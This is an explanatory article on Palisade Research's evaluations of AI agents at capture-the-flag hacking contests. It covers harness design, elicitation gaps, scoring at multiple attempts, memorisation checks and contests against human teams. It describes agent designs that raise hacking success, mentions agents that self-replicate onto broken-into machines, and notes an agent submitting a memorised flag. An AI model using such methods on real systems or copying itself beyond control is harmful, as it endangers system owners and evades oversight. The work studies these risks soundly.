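# Palisade Research's studies of AI agents' hacking ability

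## Palisade Research and how AI hacking skill is measured

Palisade Research is an American nonprofit that studies how well AI systems can hack into computers and whether people can keep control of the most capable ones. It publishes papers and builds demonstrations in which an AI system does something dangerous in a safe setting. Its staff present both to members of Congress, government officials and journalists. In its hacking studies, Palisade repeatedly argues that AI models could already do more than earlier tests had reported. Whether that is right depends on how one measures hacking skill, which involves more than counting solved puzzles.

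### The organisation

According to Impala's *Palisade Research*, a profile in a database of nonprofits, Palisade was founded in 2023 and had revenue of $3.2 million and expenses of $1.5 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, lists a $1.68 million grant to Palisade in *Palisade Research General Support*.

The executive director, Jeffrey Ladish, previously helped build the information security programme at the AI company Anthropic. Dmitrii Volkov, who leads research, worked on compilers at JetBrains and on operating systems at Kaspersky, and left a doctorate at Purdue University to join Palisade Research. In an early job advertisement, Palisade Research described a team of three, one of them part-time, and listed automated hacking first among its research areas. By then the team had shown that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could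 use known flaws to run code remotely on Windows 7 machines that lacked security updates.

Palisade's mission has changed since the advertisement, which was mainly about misuse, meaning people using current AI systems to do harm. Palisade now wants to help people and institutions "avoid permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents". This reflects a concern that software able to plan and act on its own could leave humans with no way to take back control. Hacking matters to both concerns, since a criminal can use the skill and so could an AI system that had escaped its operators.

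In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Ladish explained the reasons for giving demonstrations as well as publishing papers. He said people get lost in abstract arguments about superintelligence, and it helps them to have seen a particular system do one thing well and another badly. He also wanted to compare one generation of models with the next, so that officials could see how quickly the models were improving as well as what they could currently do. He acknowledged that a demonstration need not show any added danger. One project he described would test whether an AI system could hire gig workers for tasks close to bomb-making. He expected that it could, but thought this would make no difference to the actual risk, because anyone able to build such a system could do the damage more easily without it.

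Palisade also works on policy. In October 2024 it filed comments with the US Department of Commerce asking for stronger reporting requirements on developers of the most powerful models. In *Help keep AI under human control*, a December 2025 appeal for donations, it said it had briefed dozens of policymakers that year and opened a full-time presence in Washington under its head of policy, Dave Kasten. It also said it planned to help draft proposals. Ladish himself favours an international agreement against letting AI systems improve themselves in a runaway loop, according to the summary of his interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*.

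Palisade measures the danger of AI hacking and also cites that danger when it raises money and asks governments to act. That doesn't make its measurements wrong, but it gives readers reason to look at how Palisade produced them. *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* (Volkov, 2025) describes the precautions. An outside service records every exchange with a model, so staff cannot edit the record afterwards. The experiment's data is stored in the same repository as the code, and software builds the charts from it automatically. Anyone on the team can trace a percentage in a chart back to the transcripts behind it.

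These are good protections against invented or altered numbers, but not against earlier choices about which task to test, how many tries to allow, and which old result to compare with the new one. Those choices matter a great deal in the hacking studies.

### A hacking contest and an agent that plays it

Most of Palisade's evidence comes from capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), in which players break into or decode prepared targets to find hidden strings of text called flags. AI researchers like the format in large part because finding a flag proves that the player solved the puzzle, and a computer can check the flag instantly.

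In an invented example, the player gets a photograph, `cat.jpg`, and the hint "My cat keeps my secrets." The picture shows only a cat, but image files also carry descriptive data, such as the camera model, the date and sometimes a comment. In this file the comment reads `synt{avar_yvirf}`, which is scrambled but has the format of a flag. Moving each letter thirteen places along the alphabet turns it into `flag{nine_lives}`, which the player submits for the point.

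Palisade's first CTF study used InterCode-CTF, a 2023 benchmark of 100 puzzles taken from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. The puzzles are split very unevenly across six categories.

| Category | What the player does | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| General skills | Uses the command line, searches files, undoes simple encodings | 33 |
| Reverse engineering | Works out what a finished program does without its design notes | 27 |
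| Cryptography | Breaks or decodes ciphers | 19 |
| Forensics | Recovers hidden data from images, disks or recorded network traffic | 15 |
| Binary exploitation | Feeds a program crafted input that makes it misbehave | 4 |
| Web exploitation | Finds and uses a flaw in a website | 2 |

Binary and web exploitation, the two categories closest to what most people mean by hacking, make up six of the benchmark's hundred puzzles. The benchmark mostly measures skill at decoding data and looking through files.

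A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open `cat.jpg`. To play, it has to become an agent, which is a model that issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Software called a harness makes this possible by giving the model prompts, tools, a memory of earlier steps and a limit on turns.

Suppose an agent gets the cat puzzle. The harness sends the model the hint and prompts it for a command. The model writes `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command inside a container, a sealed-off virtual computer, and puts the output, `cat.jpg`, into the model's next prompt. That completes one turn. The model then writes `exiftool cat.jpg`, a command that prints an image's descriptive data, and the output includes the odd comment. A third command shifts the letters. The agent submits the flag on the fourth turn.

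Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) formalized this loop in *InterCode*, the paper behind the benchmark's software. The agent starts with an instruction *u*. At step *t* it takes an action *a*ₜ, the machine moves from state *s*ₜ to state *s*ₜ₊₁, and the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ₊₁, the command's printed output. When the agent submits, the environment computes a reward *r* between 0 and 1, and the success rate is the share of tasks that end with *r* = 1. This setup is called a partially observable Markov decision process. It is partially observable because the agent sees only the outputs of its commands, never the whole state of the machine, so it has to spend some turns gathering information. A CTF also gives no partial credit, so an agent that finds the comment but decodes it incorrectly gets the same zero as one that never opened the file.

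### Elicitation, and what else raises a score

Small choices in the harness can determine whether an agent reaches the flag. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), Palisade's study of InterCode-CTF, started with a setup that followed the benchmark's original design. It allowed ten actions per puzzle, kept only the last five commands and outputs in view, and cut each output off at 500 characters. An image's metadata can easily be longer than that. If the cat's comment came at character 700, the model would never receive it. If `exiftool` wasn't installed, the model would get an error message and might use up its actions looking for a substitute. Either way the attempt would count as a failure, and an evaluator might conclude that the model couldn't do forensics.

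Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance a model can give on a task without building a new model. It covers better prompts, the right tools, a longer memory and more turns. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluation reports for a model and the score better elicitation gets from the same model. In symbols, if *S*(*M*, *h*) is the score of model *M* in harness *h* on a fixed set of tasks,

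gap = *S*(*M*, *h*_best) − *S*(*M*, *h*_reported)

where *h*_best is the best harness anyone has found so far. Nobody knows the best one possible, so a measured gap is a minimum. The worry about safety follows directly. If a company or a government relies on a low score to decide that a model is harmless, and a stranger with a better harness can get a high score from that same model, then the low score gave false comfort.

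Scores also rise for reasons unrelated to this kind of gap, most obviously because the model is newer. Turtayev and colleagues ran three OpenAI models in the same plain harness, with one attempt at each of 85 puzzles. They had dropped 15 of the original 100, mostly because those puzzles needed internet resources that no longer existed. GPT-4 solved 40, and the later o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 49. The nine extra puzzles came from the change of model, so they aren't evidence of how well anyone had tested GPT-4. But GPT-4o, also newer than GPT-4, solved only 26. That score was a poor measure of what it could do, because GPT-4o did most of the work in the agent that eventually reached 95%, with o1-preview supplying a plan.

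More attempts help too. Agents behave a little differently on each run, and may solve a puzzle once and fail it the next time with identical settings. Evaluators write @k for scoring that counts a task as solved if any of *k* separate attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

so a puzzle the agent solves one time in five counts as solved about 89% of the time at @10. With ten attempts in place of one, GPT-4 went from 40 puzzles to 53 and GPT-4o from 26 to 43, with no improvement to the harness at all.

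People can reasonably disagree about whether to count repeated attempts as skill. An attacker can often try again, and in a CTF the flag shows which attempt worked. But on a real network, nine failures might alert the defenders before the tenth try. Palisade treats multiple attempts as one of its elicitation methods, so anyone comparing its results with older ones needs to know how many attempts each study allowed.

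Models may also have memorized the answers. They learn from enormous amounts of internet text, which may include published solutions to old puzzles, and they can submit a memorized flag without any hacking. Turtayev and colleagues found worrying signs of this. In one run, an agent used a website address belonging to a different puzzle and returned that puzzle's flag. The researchers thought it likely that the training data included part of the benchmark, but they could not confirm it. A better harness doesn't remove the problem and might make it worse, because extra turns give a stuck agent more chances to submit a remembered answer.

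A clean measurement of the elicitation gap would therefore keep the model and the number of attempts fixed, and use puzzles that cannot have appeared in the model's training data. Studies rarely meet all three conditions.

### The low scores that came first

The results that prompted Palisade's work come from an earlier period of AI and are weak evidence about current models. In 2023, John Yang and colleagues reported in *Language Agents as Hackers* that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks. Turtayev and colleagues reprint the results by category. GPT-4 solved 20 of the 33 general-skills tasks and both web tasks, but only 4 of the 19 in cryptography and none of the 4 in binary exploitation.

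In March 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which Google's Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks, just under 30%. They had also left out tasks, so the two percentages aren't exactly comparable. Turtayev and colleagues took the paper to suggest that models had little ability to exploit computer systems, but they also pointed to its finding that the agents often had the correct action among their options and failed to rank it first. One would expect this if a better setup, or another try, could improve the same model's results.

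Palisade had a precedent for this view. In April 2024, researchers at Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models, and found that the models were weak at exploiting software flaws. Some of the tests involved buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to a section of memory than it can hold and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who controls the excess data can sometimes take control of the program. Other tests, labeled "advanced memory corruption", involved harder flaws of a similar kind.

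Two months later Google's security research team, Project Zero, described Project Naptime, an agent design that gave models a better way to work on such problems. Turtayev and colleagues report that Naptime raised the results from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows and from 24% to 76% on advanced memory corruption. Project Zero also used repeated attempts, so some of the rise may come from the scoring rather than from better elicitation. Even so, the earlier 5% result was far below what AI could do on the buffer overflow test. Turtayev and colleagues set out to improve on DeepMind's result as Naptime had improved on Meta's.

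### Palisade's hacking studies by date

Palisade Research has published these studies of AI and hacking since October 2024:

- **17 October 2024:** *LLM Honeypot*, a network of decoy servers that watches for AI agents attacking real machines.
- **3 December 2024:** *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, the InterCode-CTF study, which went up on Palisade's website on 17 January 2025.
- **26 May 2025:** *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, on opening the work of elicitation to outside teams.
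- **4 September 2025:** *Hacking Cable*, a USB device that installs an AI agent on a computer.
- **12 September 2025:** *End-to-end hacking with AI agents*, an attack on a simulated company network.
- **20 November 2025:** *GPT-5 at CTFs*, an OpenAI model's results in elite hacking contests.
- **May 2026:** Palisade Research's *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*, on agents that copy a model onto machines they have broken into, news that reached the public through Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) among others.

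## The 2024 test of simple agents on school-level puzzles

Turtayev and colleagues report in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that a simple agent solved 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF puzzles, or 95%. DeepMind had published a score of 29%, and EnIGMA, a more elaborate agent that Talor Abramovich and colleagues described in September 2024, had reached 72%. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that language models had passed the high-school level in offensive security and that earlier studies had missed much of what the models could do. They were probably right about the earlier studies, but the jump from 29% or 72% to 95% is poor evidence for that. The paper's runs of a single model under different harnesses are better evidence.

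### The puzzles and the harness

Of the 15 puzzles that Turtayev and colleagues left out, twelve needed internet resources that had gone offline, two required looking at pictures, and one depended on a website that had since changed. These exclusions look reasonable. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, went through the same benchmark and threw out ten puzzles, nine of which are also on Palisade's list. (The tenth was one that Palisade's agent managed to solve.)

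Palisade's team started from the original setup, with its ten actions and short memory, and read the logs to see where agents went wrong. They gave the agent its full history of commands and outputs, and raised the limit on each output from 500 characters to 3,500. Agents had often found a flag with no turn left to submit it, so the team allowed more turns. They also used "structured output", an OpenAI feature that makes the model reply in a fixed format, to reduce malformed commands and badly formatted flags, and it did.

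For the last change, the team moved the agent to Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing, and installed the programs it had tried to call in earlier runs. These included `exiftool`, which an agent needs for the cat photograph. The team also added RsaCtfTool, which tries known attacks on weak encryption keys.

All of this is ordinary good practice, but the team tuned the agent on the same 85 puzzles they used for the final score. A tool list based on failures on picoCTF puzzles will suit those puzzles, so some of the improvement might not carry over to others.

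### Four agent designs

Using the better harness, the team tried several ways of organizing the model's work. In Plan&Solve, the harness first lists the files in the folder and the model writes a plan. The model then issues commands with that plan in view, and plans again before the sixth turn, when it has some results to use. This agent solved 56 of the 85 puzzles with one attempt at each.

ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022, has the model write a short thought before every command. For the cat photograph, the model might write that the picture looks ordinary, so the secret is probably in the file's descriptive data. It then picks a command based on that thought, reads the output and writes another thought. ReAct solved 71 puzzles using GPT-4o throughout, with ten turns per puzzle. Turtayev and colleagues call it their most significant improvement.

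ReAct&Plan allows 30 turns and adds one planning step before turn 12. GPT-4o still writes the thoughts and commands, but the stronger o1-preview writes the plan, which can redirect an agent that has spent eleven turns on a bad idea. ReAct&Plan solved 76 puzzles with one attempt at each and 81 with five.

The team built a Tree of Thoughts agent for the puzzles that remained. At each step, the model proposes five commands. Before trying each one, the harness resets the container and replays all the earlier commands. An evaluator picks the two most promising results, and the search continues from there. The agent solved 62 puzzles with one attempt at each, fewer than plain ReAct. Many of these puzzles need only one or two good commands, so starting again after a failure worked better than searching many branches.

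The table sets ReAct&Plan's results at five attempts beside GPT-4's from 2023.

| Category | GPT-4 in 2023, one attempt | ReAct&Plan, five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| General skills | 20 of 33 | 29 of 29 |
| Reverse engineering | 7 of 27 | 25 of 26 |
| Cryptography | 4 of 19 | 14 of 15 |
| Forensics | 7 of 15 | 10 of 12 |
| Binary exploitation | 0 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Web exploitation | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

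Turtayev and colleagues report the forensics result as 91%, but 10 of 12 is 83%. The counts add up to 81, so the error doesn't affect the total. The perfect score in binary exploitation covers only one puzzle, because the team dropped the other three in that category. Only three of the 85 puzzles involve exploiting a program or a website.

### What each part contributed

The team ran an ablation study on the agent that had solved 81 puzzles, changing one thing at a time to see which parts mattered.

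| Change | Solved, of 85 | Puzzles lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, writes the thoughts and commands | 71 | 10 |
| Original command format, no structured output | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns per puzzle, not 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| No added software packages | 78 | 3 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds, not 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan, not o1-preview | 79 | 2 |

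The team gives no margin of error, so the smaller differences, such as a loss of two or three puzzles, may be due to chance. The model and the output format clearly mattered more. The ablation doesn't include the two changes most worth testing, removing the thoughts and restoring the short memory, so the case for ReAct rests on its lead over Plan&Solve.

Five attempts also hide some of the damage, because a weakened agent gets four more chances to recover. Scoring at @k can be made steadier by running the agent more than *k* times. Wei and colleagues ran theirs twelve times on each puzzle and used a standard formula. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, the estimated chance that a random set of *k* runs contains a success is

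1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With three successes in twelve runs, there are 792 possible sets of five runs and 126 of them contain only failures, so the estimate at @5 is 1 − 126/792, or 84%. Palisade's count uses just one set of five, which leaves more to chance.

### How large the elicitation gap was

DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0, while Palisade used GPT-4o and o1-preview and never ran Gemini 1.0 in its own harness. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between 29% and 95% came from failures in DeepMind's testing and how much from a weaker model. The sets of puzzles are also hard to match up. Turtayev and colleagues write that DeepMind excluded the same 15 puzzles and seven others, which would leave 78, but they give DeepMind's result as 24 of 81.

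EnIGMA came closer to Palisade's result. It gives the model interactive tools, such as a debugger that stays open while the agent sends it more commands. Turtayev and colleagues banned such tools from their own agent and argued that it did better without them. The percentages overstate the gap, because EnIGMA's 72% is out of all 100 puzzles, while Palisade dropped 15. If those 15 count as failures, Palisade's agent solved 81 of 100, still nine more than EnIGMA. But it had five attempts, and Wei and colleagues list EnIGMA as having had only one. With one attempt, ReAct&Plan solved 76 with help from o1-preview, and ReAct with GPT-4o alone solved 71, compared with EnIGMA's 72.

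Palisade's lead of 23 percentage points over EnIGMA shrinks to roughly a tie after adjusting for the dropped puzzles, the retries and the stronger planner. A tie still supports Palisade's argument that the elaborate tools were unnecessary, because its plain agent did about as well without them.

The best evidence for an elicitation gap comes from holding GPT-4o fixed:

| GPT-4o's setup | Attempts | Turns per attempt | Solved, of 85 |
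|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 1 | 10 | 26 |
| Original harness | 10 | 10 | 43 |
| ReAct | 1 | 10 | 71 |
| ReAct&Plan, GPT-4o also planning | 5 | 30 | 79 |

The rise from 43 puzzles to 79 is large, especially with half as many attempts, but the newer agent had more tools, a longer memory and more turns (up to 150 per puzzle across its five attempts, against 100 for the older agent). The comparison between 26 and 71 is better controlled because both agents had one attempt and ten turns. They used the same model but different harnesses (the thoughts, tools, memory and output format), and the harness changes added 45 puzzles, or 53 percentage points. Palisade's chart makes this gain look smaller because its one-attempt baseline is 49, the score of o1-preview.

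GPT-4o's starting score of 26 was oddly low. The older GPT-4 solved 40 puzzles in the same harness, and the ablation suggests that GPT-4o had trouble with the original command format. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues had the same problem in 2023 in *Language Agents as Hackers*, and gave up on testing GPT-3.5 and two open models that could not reliably produce commands the harness could read. Part of the 45-puzzle gain therefore came from fixing a mismatch between a new model and an old harness. The fix still counts as elicitation, but a careful evaluator who read the logs would probably have caught the mismatch.

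It is less clear how much work the improvement took. Turtayev and colleagues write that capabilities "may be unlocked with little engineering", but Palisade Research's web post on the study says that unlocking them "required significant effort". Both can be true, since the parts are simple but finding the right combination took weeks. An outsider could copy the finished agent in an afternoon, which matters more than those weeks to someone deciding whether to trust a low score.

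### Whether the model remembered the answers

Turtayev and colleagues worried that their results were too good, so they asked the agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles and allowed it twelve turns for each. It got nine right. Seven of those took only one or two turns, which the team saw as a sign that the puzzles were straightforward.

Many correct flags can't have been lucky guesses. Yang and colleagues give an example that ends in eight characters, each with sixteen possible values, which makes more than four billion combinations. The agent must have remembered such a flag or worked it out from information in the puzzle's description.

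Nine is still far fewer than 81, so the check makes it unlikely that the agent was simply reciting memorized answers. Without those nine puzzles, the agent still solved at least 72 of the remaining 76, or about 95%. But the check only tested whether the model could produce the flags from memory. It would miss a model that had been trained on a walkthrough and could reproduce the right command but not the flag, or could produce the flag only after being shown the files. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that the check did not resolve their suspicions. They thought partial contamination might explain why GPT models started out ahead of Gemini models, but they believed the gains from better agent design were "genuine".

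The GPT-4o comparison partly supports them. The model had the same training data in both harnesses, so memory alone cannot account for the rise from 26 to 71. But the better harness may have helped it use half-remembered solutions, in which case the gain would be smaller on puzzles it had never seen. Only new puzzles can settle this, and Palisade turned to live contests the following year in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*.

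### Whether the agent beat high-school students

No students attempted the 85 puzzles under the same conditions as the agent, so the study has no human score to compare with the agent's 95%. "High school level" describes the website the puzzles came from and is a loose guide to their difficulty. Of the 14,286 people in the 2026 picoCTF competition, 4,338 were middle or high school students, according to *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs picoCTF. In earlier years, fewer than one in ten entrants typically solved a given hard puzzle.

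The puzzles in InterCode-CTF tend to be easy. Yang and colleagues included only puzzles they had solved themselves, and two of them prepared all 100 in six hours, taking an average of 3.5 minutes per puzzle and up to 15 for the difficult ones. They were experienced players, so a beginner would take longer, but the puzzles are still short. An agent that solves 95% of them has mastered introductory puzzles but isn't necessarily better than a good high-school player, who can also solve hard ones.

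A better test of the claim came in March 2025, when Anthropic entered its model Claude in that year's picoCTF contest, where the puzzles were new. Claude solved 32 of 41 puzzles and finished 297th out of 10,460 teams, which put it in the top 5% of the 6,533 teams that solved at least one. This was a later test of a different model, so it doesn't show what GPT-4o could do in 2024, but it suggests Palisade's conclusion was premature rather than wrong. Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher typed puzzles into a chat window by hand, and much faster once it had Kali Linux, which fits Palisade's point about tools.

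The comparison would be difficult to repeat now because a human baseline from picoCTF would partly measure AI's performance. In 2026 the share of entrants who solved the contest's hard puzzles roughly tripled, to above 18%, and Kearns and colleagues think AI help is the most plausible reason.

### Cheap improvement in later studies

Palisade's researchers improved their agent by hand. Wei and colleagues asked how far an attacker could get by letting a model improve itself, without expert advice or help from a stronger model. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Unlike Palisade, they split the puzzles, using 54 for development and 36 for the final test.

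The basic agent solved 58% of the test puzzles with one attempt at each. Wei and colleagues raised its score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%, using eight hours on a single high-end chip, which cost less than $36. The most effective method was simple. After each failure, the same model read the record of the attempt and wrote advice on what to stop doing and what to try next, and the harness added that advice to the next prompt. This worked better than simply retrying. Training the model on just 33 of its own successful runs also improved its performance on puzzles outside the training set.

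Much of the 40% comes from comparing many attempts with one. Wei and colleagues found larger gains when the agent could start afresh. An agent can do this with a copied file, but not with a login page that locks the account after several failures. Using their figure to forecast real attacks therefore requires knowing whether the target allows restarts.

More recent models also do better when allowed to work longer. GPT-4 in 2023 gained little from extra turns. Yang and colleagues found that it solved a puzzle in three or four turns or not at all, and that it tended to repeat commands with small changes when stuck. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models released up to November 2025. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the evaluators raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the small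 chunks of text a model reads and writes. A run at the higher limit cost around $10 on average.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a larger AISI study, drew on results from ten models on 71 CTF tasks, alongside benchmarks in other fields. Newer models generally made better use of large compute budgets, so a test with a fixed small budget can increasingly understate models' abilities as they improve. The study supports Palisade's general warning more strongly than the InterCode-CTF result does, because it covers many models and harder tasks. It also suggests that evaluators can't close the elicitation gap once and reuse the same harness for the next model.

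InterCode-CTF is no longer useful for evaluating the best models. By 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could solve half of a set of tasks that take human experts about three hours each, roughly fifty times as long as the average InterCode-CTF puzzle took its creators. Researchers still use the benchmark for much smaller models. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), for example, uses it to test models small enough to run on a user's own machine.

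## AI agents against human teams in hacking competitions

In March 2025 Palisade Research put AI agents into two live hacking contests, which had new puzzles and human scores, both missing from the InterCode-CTF study. Artem Petrov and Dmitrii Volkov report on the contests in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. They wanted to see how the agents ranked against people, and whether outsiders competing for prize money could get better hacking performance from AI models than Palisade's own staff had.

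### Two contests in March 2025

The first contest, AI vs. Humans, ran for 48 hours from 14 March. Palisade organized it with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking contests and training, and offered $7,500 in prizes. The 20 puzzles covered only cryptography and reverse engineering, and players could solve all of them on their own computers. Petrov and Volkov had aimed for a difficulty at which ReAct&Plan, Palisade's agent from 2024, would solve about half. ReAct&Plan solved 14, and four of the seven agents solved 19.

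Cyber Apocalypse, a week later, was much bigger and broader. About two thirds of its 62 puzzles required players to interact with a remote machine. Only two AI teams took part, Palisade and CAI, with four agents between them. CAI (short for Cybersecurity AI), built by the Spanish company Alias Robotics, solved 20 puzzles, the most of any agent.

| Agent | Entrant | AI vs. Humans, solved of 20 | Cyber Apocalypse, solved of 62 |
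|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Security startup | 19 (20th place) | 20 (859th) |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 (21st) | 5 (2,496th) |
| FCT | AI lab | 19 (30th) | did not enter |
| Imperturbable | Individual | 19 (33rd) | did not enter |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 (34th) | did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | Individual | 14 (65th) | did not enter |
| ReAct&Plan | Palisade | 14 (66th) | 2 (3,199th) |
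| Aider | Palisade | did not enter | 3 (2,953rd) |

These rankings look better against all registered teams than against only the teams that solved at least one puzzle. In AI vs. Humans, 20th place is in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, but the top 13% of the 158 that solved a puzzle. In Cyber Apocalypse, 859th place is in about the top 11% of the 8,129 registered teams and the top 22% of the 3,994 that solved a puzzle. (Petrov and Volkov give 10% and 21%, which is slightly generous.) The second comparison is fairer, since a team that never solved a puzzle may not have tried.

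The first contest was also too easy to separate the best agents. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20 puzzles, and CAI came in directly behind them. Every AI team missed the same puzzle, so speed determined the order of the leading agents, and speed depended partly on luck. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that the researcher in charge of Anthropic's entry was moving into a new apartment and started Claude 32 minutes late. Claude finished 30th, which suggests it was the team that Palisade lists as FCT. Anthropic estimates that Claude would have beaten every other AI team if it had started on time.

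The number of AI teams is uncertain. Anthropic and Hack The Box both count eight. Hack The Box reports that five of them solved 19 puzzles each, while Palisade reports that four did, so Palisade's list may be missing a team.

CAI's places don't reflect a full contest either. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) write in *CAI* that they stopped the agent after three hours in both events. It was then 6th in the first and 22nd in the second, and it fell as other teams kept playing. Its final places probably understate what it could have done with more time. But its three-hour places overstate how well it did against human teams, because they had days to finish and many would have spread out the work.

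Petrov and Volkov describe the AI vs. Humans entrants as fully autonomous. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call their setup "mostly autonomous", with minimal human supervision. Anthropic's entry seems to have needed less help, since the researcher went back to carrying boxes while Claude read the puzzle files and submitted flags.

### Whether prize money gets more out of AI models

Petrov and Volkov propose elicitation bounties, which are prizes for outside teams that get the best performance out of AI models on a task. The bounties would supplement the tests that AI companies and safety institutes run in-house. Any single team has blind spots, and better methods often come from accumulated know-how or luck, so it helps to have many teams trying at once. Organizers already hold hundreds of capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs) a year, and adding an AI track to one of them should be fairly cheap.

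CAI's result in Cyber Apocalypse is the best evidence for bounties. CAI solved four times as many puzzles as Palisade's best agent, so anyone relying only on Palisade's agents would have badly underestimated what AI could do in that contest.

But Palisade had not designed its harness to work with remote machines, so the harness had little chance of solving about 41 of the 62 puzzles. A bounty can expose this sort of oversight, but Palisade could have fixed it without outside talent, so the gap is weak evidence that outsiders are better at elicitation. The oversight may not fully explain the gap, because about 21 puzzles needed no remote machine and Claude Code still solved only five.

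In AI vs. Humans, where remote machines didn't matter, the outsiders lost their advantage. Palisade's second agent was an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a prompt telling it to solve CTF puzzles. It solved 19, the same as CAI, which had taken about 500 hours to develop. Imperturbable also solved 19 after 17 hours of development, much of it spent on prompts that stopped the model from guessing flags and made it inspect the puzzle first. CAI's extra development time might have helped in a harder contest.

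A later experiment gives a cleaner comparison because it held the model fixed. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran four agent designs, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 17 new puzzles of a university contest. A company's proprietary agent solved 12, Claude Code solved 11, and two agents from academic research solved 7 and 3. The harness still mattered a great deal, but the ordinary commercial tool did almost as well as the specialist one. With Haiku 3.5, an older and weaker model, none of the agents solved more than three.

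These results favor trying several harnesses, including the obvious commercial ones, before trusting a low score. Whether that takes a bounty is less clear.

Palisade also had trouble recruiting teams. It invited nine startups that build AI hacking tools, expecting them to want the publicity, but none accepted. Petrov and Volkov suggest that such companies either don't need public proof or get it elsewhere, such as from rankings in programs that pay for reports of real software flaws. Alias Robotics entered without an invitation and won $750, or $1.50 for each hour it had spent on CAI. The company was building CAI anyway, so for the prize money Palisade mostly got to see work that already existed. Teams with no such reason to enter might stay away, and those teams could have the best tools.

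Larger prizes may attract more AI teams. Later in 2025, Hack The Box ran Neurogrid, a contest for AI teams. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that 155 teams took part. CAI solved 41 of 45 challenges and won the top prize of $50,000. Interest in AI hacking had also grown by then, so the prize money may not explain all of the extra entrants.

### Measuring AI ability in hours of human work

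Because AI agents left many Cyber Apocalypse puzzles unsolved, Petrov and Volkov could also estimate how hard a puzzle had to be before the agents usually failed. They used the 50% time horizon, the time humans need for tasks that an AI solves half the time. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

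The method starts with a list of tasks, the time *t* that people took on each, and whether the AI succeeded. It then fits a curve for the AI's chance of success:

P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The fitted values of *h* and β are those that best match the successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour, β is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, the AI would solve 73% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 12% of four-hour tasks.

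For Cyber Apocalypse, Petrov and Volkov estimate the horizon at about one hour of effort from a median participant. The chart they cite uses human times from the top 1% of teams, and The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports its value as 1.3 hours. "Median participant" may therefore mean a typical member of a strong group rather than a typical entrant. Petrov and Volkov also tried other cutoffs for who counts as an expert and got estimates of a similar order of magnitude, though these could still differ considerably.

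The human times are rough. Hack The Box starts the clock when a participant first downloads the puzzle's files or starts its remote machine, and stops it when they submit the flag. Someone who downloads ten puzzles on Friday evening, sleeps, and solves the last one on Sunday appears to have worked on it for a day and a half. The times can also be too short, because three teammates who solve a puzzle together in an hour may have put in three hours of work. People who gave up have no finishing time, so the times for hard puzzles come only from those good enough to solve them.

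Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compare CAI with the fastest human times in contests, but those times can differ greatly from the time people spent working. On one "very easy" forensics puzzle, the fastest human time was more than two days, and CAI needed 60 seconds. On another with the same rating, the fastest human took ten seconds. It is hard to believe that the first puzzle took anyone two days of work, so claims that an AI is thousands of times faster than people on such puzzles mean very little.

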